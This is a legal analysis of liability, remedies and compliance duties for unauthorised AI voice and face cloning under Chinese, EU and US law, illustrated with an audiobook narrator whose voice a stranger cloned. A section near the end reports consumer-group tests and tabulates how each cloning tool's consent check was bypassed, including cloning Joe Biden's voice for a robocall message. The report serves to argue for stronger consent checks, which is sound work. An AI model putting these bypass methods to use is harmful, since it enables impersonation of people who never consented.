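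### Europe: hosts and the *Russmedia* ruling

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for information that a user asked it to store as long as it does not know that the information is illegal. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access to it. A precise notice gives it that knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Member states may not require hosts to monitor everything they store. A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the person whose voice or face was cloned has a claim under national law.

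A provider probably cannot use this exemption for what its model generates. The user supplied the narrator's sample, but the cloned reading is new. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has also long refused the exemption to services that play an active role in the content.

The same court exposed some hosts to a much greater risk of liability on 2 December 2025, in *X v Russmedia Digital*. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace website, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which ran the site, deleted the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

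The court held that Russmedia was jointly responsible for the data under the General Data Protection Regulation because it had published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes and its terms allowed it to reuse what users posted. The claims about the woman were sensitive data even though they were false. Such a marketplace must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data, including claims about a person's sex life, before it publishes them. It must check whether the advertiser is the person concerned and, if not, refuse publication unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. The hosting exemption did not excuse Russmedia from these duties.

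The case concerned an older directive whose hosting rule is now in the Digital Services Act. The reasoning should also apply to the Act, because both laws leave data protection law unchanged.

The ruling is valuable to victims of sexual deepfakes, because Russmedia's quick deletion had not protected the woman. But a site must identify its users to check who is advertising, and small sites may refuse anything that looks risky. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, had recommended treating the marketplace as a company that merely processes data for its advertisers. The ruling concerns marketplaces, and it is unclear how far it applies to a social network that receives millions of posts an hour.

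It gives the audiobook narrator much less. An ordinary reading of a novel reveals nothing sensitive about her, so the website can probably wait for her notice before acting.

### A voice model that one user in a thousand misuses

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose voice service with a million users. Most clone their own voices or those of people who have agreed, to dub videos, record audiobooks or speak again after an illness. About a thousand clone people without permission, and one of them is the stranger. A second company developed the model. The likely results are as follows, with German law standing in for the national rules that the EU leaves to its members:

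| | China | Tennessee | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Host | Liable if it ignores a notice or an obvious infringement | Unclear, because Section 230 may protect it | Liable if it ignores a valid notice |
| Provider | Liable if it ignores a notice, and earlier if it was at fault | Probably not liable | A court can probably order it to stop after notice |
| Developer | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |

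In China, the provider differs from the company behind the AI companion because the provider's service neither collects nor recommends celebrities' voices. The provider knows that roughly a thousand users are misusing the service but not which ones, so the red flag rule should not make it liable for all of them. The narrator would have a stronger argument that the provider omitted an easy precaution, such as asking users to read a random sentence aloud and comparing the recording with the uploaded sample. This check would have stopped the stranger, but it would also have stopped a man who has lost his speech and has only old recordings, so a reasonable provider would need another procedure for him.

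Once the narrator complains, the provider must try to stop new clones of her voice. It could turn her recordings into a speaker embedding and compare later uploads with it. Xu's limits on the duty make sense because, if the provider sets the similarity threshold too low, it will block other women who sound like her and want to clone their own voices.

The developer has less control, particularly if it has published the model for anyone to download, because it cannot then block a voice on other people's computers. Under Article 2 of the Opinion, courts should distinguish general from specialised models and open from closed ones when they divide responsibility. Courts may also exempt developers who release code modules free of charge and disclose their functions and security risks. But that rule is in the Opinion's part on intellectual property, and a complete voice model is arguably more than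 a code module, so the developer would do better to argue that it was not at fault.

In Tennessee, the fact that 999 of every thousand users are legitimate is strong evidence that the tool's primary purpose is lawful. The narrator's complaint would give the provider notice of one misuse, but it would not change that purpose. The Act's other rule, which covers knowingly making a person's voice available to the public, does not fit well either, because the provider sends the file to one user, who then publishes it. A provider that keeps cloning her voice after her complaint therefore runs a much greater risk in China than in Tennessee.

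If a company contributed to an infringement and neglected a reasonable duty to check, German courts can order it to stop. That duty usually begins when the company receives notice of the infringement. The narrator could also argue under data protection law that the embedding of her voice is biometric data, so the provider needed her explicit consent before it made the first clone. The provider would reply that the regulation gives biometric data special protection only when a company uses them to identify someone, and that it used hers to imitate her.

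## What can a victim obtain, and do the remedies work?

A victim of cloning may want removal of the clone, a public correction or money. Chinese courts can order all three in one judgment. In *Yin*, the court ordered apologies and payment of 250,000 yuan. German courts readily order removal and payment but not apologies. American law relies more on damages.

### Stopping the clone

A final judgment often comes too late to contain the harm. Wang waited about twenty months between learning of the disputed voice and winning her appeal. Article 997 of China's Civil Code lets a victim ask for an injunction much earlier. The victim needs evidence that someone is violating their personality rights or is about to, and that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. The article does not also require a lawsuit.

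Article 8 of the 2026 Opinion applies this rule to AI. Si Yanli of the Supreme People's Court gave the example of a victim whose face appears in AI-made sexual rumours. A court can order the user to stop, and the platform and the AI provider to keep the harm from spreading. The nurse in the earlier example could therefore seek orders against the porter, the messaging service and the company behind his deepfake tool. The audiobook narrator might find an injunction harder to get, because she has mainly lost a fee, which a court can compensate with damages.

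In Germany, the narrator could apply for a preliminary injunction, which courts sometimes grant within days. She would have to hurry, since the Munich courts normally treat a case as urgent only if the claimant applies within a month of learning of the violation. The court can fine the stranger up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, payable to the state. American courts can also issue injunctions, but the First Amendment makes them reluctant to stop speech before a trial.

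### Apologies

Under Article 995 of the Chinese Civil Code, claims for an apology, restoration of reputation or an end to the infringement never expire. A damages claim normally expires three years after the victim learns of the injury and who caused it.

Article 1000 requires an apology to match the circumstances of the infringement and the reach of its effects. According to WIPO's summary of *Yin*, the court granted the apology Yin requested because it met this test. Apologies on the defendants' own video platforms, as in the actress Dilraba's case, should reach some of the people who saw the drama. If a defendant refuses to apologize, the court can publish a notice or the judgment and charge the defendant for it.

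The audience learns from a forced apology that the victim never agreed to the clone, even if the apology is insincere. German courts can order someone to retract a false statement of fact, but this helps little if the clone only read a novel aloud. An American court would probably refuse to order an apology, because the First Amendment also limits compelled speech. For sexual deepfakes, a widely published apology can do harm by prompting people to look for the picture. The nurse might prefer a letter to the three colleagues who saw it, and Article 1000 would support that.

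### How courts set damages

Article 1182 of the Chinese Code bases compensation for financial harm on either the victim's loss or the infringer's gain. If neither can be established and the parties cannot agree, the court sets a sum according to the circumstances. The court in *Yin* set the sum this way. For online infringements, a judicial interpretation caps sums set this way at 500,000 yuan and lets victims recover reasonable costs, including lawyers' fees. Article 1183 also allows compensation for mental distress, but only if the distress is serious.

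In Germany, a victim can claim a notional licence fee even if the defendant was not at fault. The fee depends on how well known the victim is and how widely the defendant used the clone. In the Berlin case it was €2,000 per video. If the defendant was at fault, the victim may claim the defendant's profit instead.

Remedies vary among American states. Illinois lets a victim claim actual damages, the defendant's profits or both, with a minimum of $1,000. To claim profits, the victim only has to prove the defendant's gross revenue, and the defendant must prove any expenses to be deducted. California sets a minimum of $750 for living people, which is oddly low compared with the $10,000 it sets for unauthorised replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings. The federal NO FAKES bill would set damages of $5,000 per work when the defendant is an individual.

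Suppose the stranger's audiobook lasts ten hours and sells 1,000 copies at $8 each. After expenses of $3,000, he has made $5,000. A narrator of this standing would charge $150 an hour to license a cloned reading, and the stranger would have made half as much profit with an ordinary synthetic voice. At 6.75 yuan to the dollar, and leaving out distress and legal costs, the awards might be:

| Method | Calculation | Award |
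|---|---|---|
| China, infringer's gain | Half of the $5,000 profit | $2,500 |
| China, court's estimate | Zhou's 20,000 yuan as a guide | About $3,000 |
| Germany, licence fee | 10 hours at $150 | $1,500 |
| Illinois, statutory minimum | Fixed by law | $1,000 |
| Illinois, damages and profits | $1,500 unpaid fee, plus the $1,000 of profit from her voice that remains after deducting it | $2,500 |

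The narrator would take the larger Illinois sum. The two methods can give results that are further apart on other facts. If the stranger gives the audiobook away, he has no profit to hand over, but the German fee stays the same. If he sells 100,000 copies and his expenses rise in proportion, the profit from her voice is $250,000, while a flat licence fee is still $1,500. A German court could award more by assuming the parties would have agreed on a royalty.

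Damages based on a licence fee are worth least to people who do not normally license their face or voice. Someone whose face would rent for $15, the bottom of the range on the Chinese platforms, would benefit far more from a fixed minimum award.

### Would these awards deter anyone?

An infringer ordered to pay a licence fee pays what he should have paid in the first place. Even an award of his whole gain deters him only if he expects to be caught. If each infringer gains $2,500 and one victim in ten recovers that amount, the average infringer pays $250 and keeps $2,250. The award would have to be $25,000 to remove the expected gain.

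Punitive damages can close that gap. The jury in *Waits* awarded $375,000 in compensation, including $200,000 for injured feelings, and $2 million in punitive damages. Illinois also allows punitive damages for wilful violations. Chinese law allows them only where a statute provides for them, and no statute does so for a cloned voice or face as such. When a seller defrauds consumers with an AI imitation of a celebrity, the celebrity therefore cannot receive punitive damages, but the 2026 Opinion supports them for the consumers, who are entitled to three times the price under consumer law.

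German law has no punitive damages either, but its courts have developed a partial substitute. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice held that compensation for a magazine's invented interview with Caroline of Monaco, a deliberate violation, should act as a deterrent and take the publisher's profit into account. A Hamburg court then raised her award from 30,000 to 180,000 marks. An invented interview given by an AI clone would be a very similar case, but the rule requires a serious intrusion, and a competent audiobook in a cloned voice is probably not one.

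Chinese regulators can also impose fines. After fraudsters used AI to impersonate the retail executive Yu Donglai, authorities in Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). The fine is twice what Wang, Zhou and Peng won in court combined, but none of it compensates the person impersonated.

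### What the enforcement figures count

The Guangzhou Internet Court in China has heard about 700 AI face cases in three years, or roughly 230 a year. The figure comes from National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, and was cited in a Rest of World report that The Next Web summarises. It does not show how many claimants won, what they received or how many victims never sued.

The second comes from ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and Hongguo, which says it has removed over 85,000 videos with unauthorised AI copies of faces and voices since early 2026. StreamingMeme's *Douyin removes 538k videos amid wider China AI content crackdown* summarises a Global Times report that over 538,000 videos have been removed from Douyin alone this year. The larger count may be later or cover more kinds of violation. China Daily (2026) reports that Hongguo removed 670 animated dramas in the first quarter on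 suspicion of using people's faces without consent. Yicai Global's *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside* describes what appear to be the same 670 as violations "involving AI-generated materials", which could include violations unrelated to anyone's face.

The third number is the largest but the least informative about cloning. The South China Morning Post reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had removed more than 5.61 million items in a campaign against AI misuse. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, but the regulator gave no separate total for impersonation. The count covers only the campaign's second phase. The first phase, which began in April, removed over six million items,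 according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026).

None of these figures measures deterrence, because a removal count depends on how many clones people upload and what share of them the platform finds. If people upload 100,000 clones and the platform finds half, it removes 50,000. It removes the same number if uploads double and it finds only a quarter. A falling count could mean that people are uploading fewer clones or that the platform is finding a smaller share of them.

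Douyin's enforcement figures do not clearly show whether bans deter impersonators. In September 2025 it banned more than 1,000 accounts that impersonated Yu. KrASIA's *Douyin cracks down on AI imposters* reports that by early November the platform had penalised over 11,000 accounts in a crackdown on AI impersonators that followed fake livestreams of the actress Wen Zhengrong. The first bans evidently did not deter everyone, but the second number may be higher partly because Douyin searched harder. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to check random samples of videos at intervals and estimate what share contain unauthorised clones.

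### Finding out, and finding the defendant

A victim cannot use any of these remedies until she learns of the clone, and many learn by accident. Christine Li, one of the two people who recognised themselves in *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, said the makers had used photographs she had taken two years earlier (RTÉ). TechNode (2026) reports that after a complaint, Hongguo spent 72 hours on its review before removing the series. That is fairly quick, though slower than the 48 hours American platforms have to remove intimate images. The series had already drawn its audience by the time it was removed.

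Late discovery can also bar a claim. In New York, a victim has one year from first publication to sue under sections 50 and 51, even if she didn't know about the publication. The state's highest court applied this rule in 2007 against a man who had discovered a street photograph of himself years after it was first exhibited. German law gives victims of hidden clones more time to claim damages. The period is normally three years and starts at the end of the year in which the victim learned, or should have learned, of the injury and who caused it.

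Anonymous infringers are less of a problem in China than elsewhere, because platforms must verify users' identities and a court can order them to disclose a user's name and contact details. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the platform hand over its records, but these may reveal only a throwaway email address. Orders against platforms and AI providers are therefore particularly useful when nobody can identify the user.

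Victims can struggle to obtain a remedy from a foreign infringer even when they know who he is. The Munich narrator has an easier case because the stranger lives in Copenhagen. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that victims of online violations can sue for their whole loss in the country where their main interests lie, and Denmark would enforce the German judgment. If he lived outside Europe, enforcement would depend on the law of his country. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would not help her, because it excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property.

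Victims also have to weigh the cost of suing. Chinese court fees are low, between 100 and 500 yuan for a personality-rights claim plus a small percentage of any damages above 50,000 yuan. Evidence costs more. Wang had to pay for a notary and an expert comparison. A German claimant who loses must pay the other side's statutory legal costs. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyer, and a lawyer who charges $400 an hour would use up the narrator's $2,500 in just over six hours. An Illinois court may order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, but she cannot count on it. For small claims, a free complaint to the platform is often the only remedy worth pursuing.

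How well such complaints work depends on the law behind them. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half the images as copyright infringements and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in over three weeks. The experiment was small and predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it suggests that platforms respond faster when ignoring a complaint could make them liable. There seems to be no comparable study of cloned voices or Chinese victims.

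## What must developers do now?

What a victim can recover often depends on which precautions the company behind the cloning tool took before she complained, such as asking whose voice the user had uploaded or keeping a log. Some of these precautions are legal duties that regulators can enforce even if nobody has been harmed. Others only reduce the company's risk of losing a lawsuit, and a few go beyond anything the law requires.

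Suppose a company in Shanghai has built its own speech model and offers text-to-speech with voice cloning to two million monthly users in China, the EU and the United States. It is therefore both a developer and a provider. It has hired 100 narrators to supply stock voices, copied a large amount of public audio to train the model, and lets users upload a sample of any voice they want to clone. The stranger who cloned the audiobook narrator is one of its users.

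### Collecting recordings

The hired narrators are the simplest case. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to get separate consent to process sensitive data such as a voiceprint, so it must ask each narrator specifically about cloning rather than rely on a general clause in her contract.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for any use of a recording of an identifiable person. Consent is one basis, but a narrator can withdraw it at any time, which would cause problems for a company that has already sold her voice to thousands of customers. The company may prefer to rely on its contract with her. That basis covers only uses necessary to perform the contract, so the company can rely on it to sell her voice if she agreed to supply a stock voice, but not if she only agreed to record a few advertisements.

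No general federal statute governs this step in the United States. Illinois requires written notice and a written release before a company collects a voiceprint. Whether the speaker embedding in a cloning tool counts as a voiceprint is arguable, but a release is easy to get. In other states, the main risk is a lawsuit like the one against Lovo, in which the people who bought actors' recordings for the company had promised to use them only for limited purposes.

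Users' uploads are harder to handle because the speaker may not know about them. China's deep synthesis rules have applied since 10 January 2023 to services that use AI to generate or alter text, sound or images. Under Article 14, a company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. The duty also applies to developers that only supply the technology. Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation limits the duty to "significant editing functions", but the Chinese text has no such limit.

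Article 14 does not expressly require the company to check that the speaker agreed. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the company has to build a separate consent pop-up into the process. But the stranger can click through the pop-up and clone the narrator anyway, and the company will have complied. It may still lose a lawsuit, because the 2026 Opinion directs courts to consider what a provider did to prevent infringement. The company must also verify users' identities, for instance by phone or identity card number, before it lets them publish anything through the service, which at least gives the narrator someone to sue.

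The GDPR is stricter on proof. If the company relies on the speaker's consent, it must be able to show that she gave it, and a box ticked by the stranger doesn't show that. The company could argue that it only processes the sample on the user's behalf, in which case the user would need a lawful basis. The *Russmedia* ruling makes that argument riskier, and the argument fails if the company also uses the samples to improve its own model.

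A company that sends European samples to Shanghai must also show that the data will receive essentially the same protection there. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly because TikTok had not shown this for European data that its staff in China could access.

### Training the model

In China, the 2026 Opinion generally lets the company train on public recordings of people it has never dealt with, within a reasonable scope, unless they have expressly refused. Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law already contained almost the same rule for public information in general, so the Opinion mainly confirms that training an AI model can count as a reasonable use.

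In March 2026 more than 20 voice actors at a well-known Chinese dubbing company forbade anyone to collect their voices for AI training without permission, according to Legal Daily's *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* (2026). The Opinion does not seem to prescribe a form for refusals, so a public statement should count, at least against a developer that knew of it. A developer can easily check its list of sources for these names if the audio files carry credits, but many files have none.

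Since August 2023, providers that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have also had to use training data from lawful sources. The rule does not cover a laboratory that trains a model only for research or internal use. Xie and his colleagues advise providers to keep a register of where their data came from.

In the EU, the company will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, since it cannot get consent from everyone in a large collection of public audio. It must show that its aim is lawful, that it needs the recordings, and that the speakers' interests do not outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can use this legal basis, but only after assessing each case. The company should find it easier to justify a model that learns general pronunciation than one that can reproduce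 a particular speaker's voice on request. If a speaker objects, the company must stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. The state does not require them to get speakers' consent for training. A narrator will rarely be able to tell from the summary whether the data includes her audiobooks, though the summary might justify asking.

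A company can also inherit a consent problem from software it builds on. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study by an independent researcher, used a public encoder (a program that turns voices into embeddings) made for the style of acting in Japanese visual novels. The encoder's makers reportedly trained it on about 6.95 million clips from commercial games without the actors' consent. The researcher found no ready-made alternative based on consent, and also cloned actors who had not agreed. The paper defends this as proportionate to the aim of defending against cloning, but admits that the tension remains.

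Even a properly licensed dataset may not be enough. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) points out that licences for recordings do not in themselves amount to consent to clone the speakers, as the court also decided in *Yin*. The researchers had no such consent, so they voluntarily restrict their synthetic audio to approved non-commercial research, a limit that a company selling voices could not adopt.

Good records mainly protect developers against lawsuits. The company that Wang sued in Shanghai lost partly because it could not explain where its voice came from, and Zhao expects records of training data to matter in court as well as for compliance. A pilot scheme in Beijing suggests what a record could contain. In June 2026 a virtual idol called Yuri received China's first "digital performer card", for which applicants must prove identity and ownership. Zhang Zizhong, a researcher at Zhejiang University,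 told Legal Daily that such files could in future state whose face and voice a character uses, for how long and for what purposes. Our company could keep a similar file for each of its 100 stock voices.

### Releasing the tool

In China, a company with a tool that generates voices must assess the tool's security or have someone else assess it. If the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also file its algorithm with the regulator. Since 1 September 2025, the company has had to follow the China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which require two kinds of label.

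One label is meant for people, and in an audio file it can be a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The other is embedded in the file's metadata and contains the provider's identity and a number for the content. App stores have to check whether an app generates synthetic content and labels it properly. A user can ask for a file without the audible label, but the company must first make the user responsible for labelling it. The company must also record who received the file and keep that record for at least six months.

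Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the provider must mark synthetic audio, pictures, video and text in a machine-readable form, and the deployer, or professional user, must tell the audience that a deepfake is artificial. The stranger sells his audiobook, so he is a deployer and must disclose that the reading is artificial if it would pass for a real one.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). If our company launched its first version in May, that deadline passed only days ago. A new system launched in October had to comply from its first day. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), which also notes that the European Commission published its final guidelines on Article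 50 on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began.

The accompanying code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June, is voluntary. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the first draft in some respects but more detailed on technical requirements. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they meet the marking and labelling duties, as Ropes & Gray explain. Other companies must still comply with Article 50 and show in some other way that their method works.

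American disclosure duties depend on the state and on who is using the voice:

- California's AI Transparency Act covers providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a disclosure in generated pictures, video and audio, let users add a visible or audible one, and offer a free tool for detecting the company's own output. Legislators moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026.
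- New York has required advertisers since June 2026 to disclose "synthetic performers". The law exempts audio advertisements and does not cover a performer whom people can recognise as a real person, so it does nothing for the narrator.
- Utah requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers to admit this if a customer clearly asks. This would apply to a shop that answers calls with one of our company's voices, but not normally to the company itself.

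### Companions and digital humans

Additional rules for AI that people talk to as if it were a person took effect in China on 15 July 2026. According to Hong Kong China News Agency, they cover services that provide sustained emotional interaction by simulating a human personality and way of communicating, but exclude customer service, work assistants and education. The rules therefore do not apply to a tool that reads audiobooks.

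The rules apply if the company adds a companion that talks to a user every evening in his dead grandmother's voice. The company must remind users that they are talking to AI, and Xinhua reports that it may not encourage emotional dependence. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), Duan, Wang and colleagues, also at Han Kun, explain that using data to train such models requires separate consent, so companies that rely on letting users opt out may have to change their systems. The company must also carry out a security assessment at launch and when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, which would exclude a teenage grandchild.

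China's rules on digital humans are not yet law. The Chinese internet regulator published a draft in April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. On 5 August Chen Bing of Nankai University was still urging the authorities to bring it into force, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft would forbid modelling a digital human on a particular person's likeness or voice without that person's consent, and would require the provider to cancel the digital human if the person withdrew it. A "digital human" label would have to stay on screen throughout. As Chen describes them, digital humans simulate human appearance, so a service that only produces voices would probably fall outside the draft. If our company plans to add talking faces, it would be prudent to design them now so that any one of them can be deleted.

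### Do cloning tools check for consent?

Few of these rules clearly require a company to verify that the speaker agreed, and most companies tested did not do so effectively. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports reported that four of the six voice-cloning companies it assessed had not taken basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami gives the results for each product.

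The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested Speechify, one of the six, again with law students from UCLA, and in July 2026 asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a prompt to read a script aloud, which users would naturally take for a safeguard. But Speechify did not compare what users said with the script, and they could skip the step by uploading a file. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that told voters to skip a primary election.

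Some developers check more carefully. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish text-to-speech system, describes a check that requires a live reading in the same voice as the uploaded recordings. The check applies only to "professional" clones, which require further training. For instant clones, the company, by its own account, relies on the user's statement.

| Check | Where testers or the developer found it | How to get round it |
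|---|---|---|
| Tick a box | ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo in 2025 | Tick it falsely |
| Record the voice live | Resemble AI in 2025 | Play a recording from a computer |
| Read a script that nobody checks | Speechify in 2026 | Say anything, or upload a file |
| Record a specific consent statement | Descript in 2025 | Make the statement with another company's clone |
| Read live and match the speaker | Alania-2's professional clones | Use the instant clone instead |

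The 2025 products may have changed, and no court has tested an advocacy group's allegations in the complaint against Speechify. But the testers got past the checks without special skill, so the stranger probably would not have needed any either.

The weakness in Descript's check is the most troubling because it lies outside the company's control. A user can clone the narrator's voice with a less careful service, then use the clone to read Descript's consent statement. Voluntary checks by individual companies therefore cannot solve the problem alone, and careful companies may lose customers to competitors that require less proof of consent. This is a good argument for a binding duty to verify consent.

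In its complaint, the group argues that American law already comes close to requiring real checks before a voice is cloned. A practice is unfair under the Federal Trade Commission Act if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The group says cloning without real checks meets this test, since a person cannot avoid being cloned from a few seconds of audio. It also calls the script prompt deceptive because it suggests a protection that does not exist. This second argument is easier to prove but narrower, since it would not reach a company that offers only a tick-box and makes no claims about it.

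Effective checks can also block honest users. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, of whom a thousand misuse it, a check that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest users would turn away almost 10,000 people to stop at most a thousand.

Checks also raise a data protection problem. Our company can argue that cloning a voice does not use biometric data to identify anyone, but it cannot argue this about a system that compares two voices to confirm who is speaking. That comparison will normally require the speaker's explicit consent. *Alania-2* asks for separate consent to the comparison and keeps the embeddings only in memory. An honest user can easily agree to that, so the problem calls for careful design but does not justify leaving the check out.

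### Why a label does not cure missing consent

A developer cannot make up for weak consent checks with good labels, because labels inform listeners without letting the speaker decide how her voice is used. If a stranger clones a narrator's voice for an audiobook and discloses this in a spoken notice and accurate metadata, nobody is deceived, but the narrator still loses her fee and her say over what her voice reads.

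Labelling a clone usually does not remove the need for consent. China's Civil Code requires consent and makes no exception for labelled clones. The preamble to the AI Act states that meeting the transparency duties does not make the output lawful under other rules. In *Lovo*, the company's openness about selling clones defeated the actors' false advertising claim but not their publicity claim. A label does help a defendant under the French offence and the Danish draft, because those rules mainly target deception.

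A provider that offers an AI clone in the EU or China must mark its output even if the person cloned has consented. Michael Caine, for example, has agreed to his clone, but listeners may still want to know that he did not record the words himself.

Labels can nevertheless help a victim find out who cloned her. The embedded label that China requires in a file's metadata identifies the provider and gives the file a number. If the metadata survive and the provider's logs link that number to an account, the narrator can trace a copy on another website back to the stranger. Chinese law forbids people to remove the labels, but the stranger could easily lose the metadata by converting the file. A watermark, a signal hidden in the sound itself, is harder to remove, but *Alania-2* reports that its developers do not yet add one.

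### Answering complaints

Chinese law requires the company to have an accessible complaints channel, with a published procedure and response time, already in place when the narrator writes to it. The deep synthesis rules also require the company to act against illegal content, keep records and report to the authorities, but they set no fixed number of hours for doing so. The larger risk for the company is that it can become liable for new clones if it responds too slowly to her notice.

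Under the GDPR, an audiobook narrator whose voice a stranger has cloned can demand that the developer give her a copy of her data and erase it. The developer normally has one month to respond. Deleting the saved clone is simple. If her audiobooks were also in the training data, removing their influence may mean retraining the model, so the developer has a strong incentive to exclude the recordings of people who object before training starts. American federal law sets no general deadline for responding to complaints about cloned voices. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule covers only intimate images on platforms where users share content.

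Preventing new clones of the narrator's voice is harder than deleting an existing one. If the company compares every new upload with an embedding of her voice, it also processes the voices of everyone else who uploads a sample, and it would need their explicit consent or another exception. If the company makes consent a condition of using the service, a European regulator may doubt that users gave it freely. Blocking the exact file that the stranger uploaded avoids this problem, but he could still upload another eight seconds from the same audiobook.

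The company must also decide how long to keep evidence. The developers of *Alania-2* delete uploaded recordings seven days after training, which is good for privacy. But a narrator who discovers her clone a month later may need proof of what the user supplied. A sensible compromise is to delete the recording but keep the user's identity, the time of the upload, the statement of consent and a digital fingerprint of the file. In China the company has less choice, because Article 16 of the deep synthesis rules requires it to mark the content and save logs. The English translation says "or" instead of "and", so a foreign company could wrongly conclude that a label is enough.

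### The main duties as of December 2026

| Duty | Source | Who is bound | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for sensitive data such as voiceprints | China, Personal Information Protection Law | Organisations and people that process the data | 1 November 2021 |
| Prompt users to obtain the speaker's separate consent; assess voice tools | China, deep synthesis rules | Providers and developers that supply the technology | 10 January 2023 |
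| Verify users' identities; handle complaints; keep logs | China, deep synthesis rules | Providers | 10 January 2023 |
| Lawful training data | China, generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | August 2023 |
| Visible or audible labels and embedded labels | China, labelling measures | Providers; platforms and app stores must carry out checks | 1 September 2025 |
| Separate consent for training; reminders; security assessments | China, rules on human-like AI | Providers of sustained emotional interaction | 15 July 2026 |
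| Stay within a reasonable scope when training on public data; respect refusals | China, Personal Information Protection Law, as applied to AI by the 2026 Opinion | Developers | Law: 1 November 2021; Opinion: 7 September 2026 |
| Consent for digital humans; cancellation on withdrawal | China, draft measures | Nobody yet | Not final |
| Lawful basis; normally explicit consent for biometric identification; response to requests | EU, GDPR | Organisations that decide why and how to use the data | 25 May 2018 |
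| Machine-readable marking | EU, AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclosure of deepfakes | EU, AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Written release for voiceprints | Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | Private companies | 2008 |
| Disclosure of AI when a customer asks | Utah, AI statute | Businesses dealing with consumers | May 2024 |
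| Summary of training data | California, training data statute | Developers | 1 January 2026 |
| Disclosure of synthetic performers | New York, advertising law | Advertisers | June 2026 |
| Embedded disclosure and detection tool | California, AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
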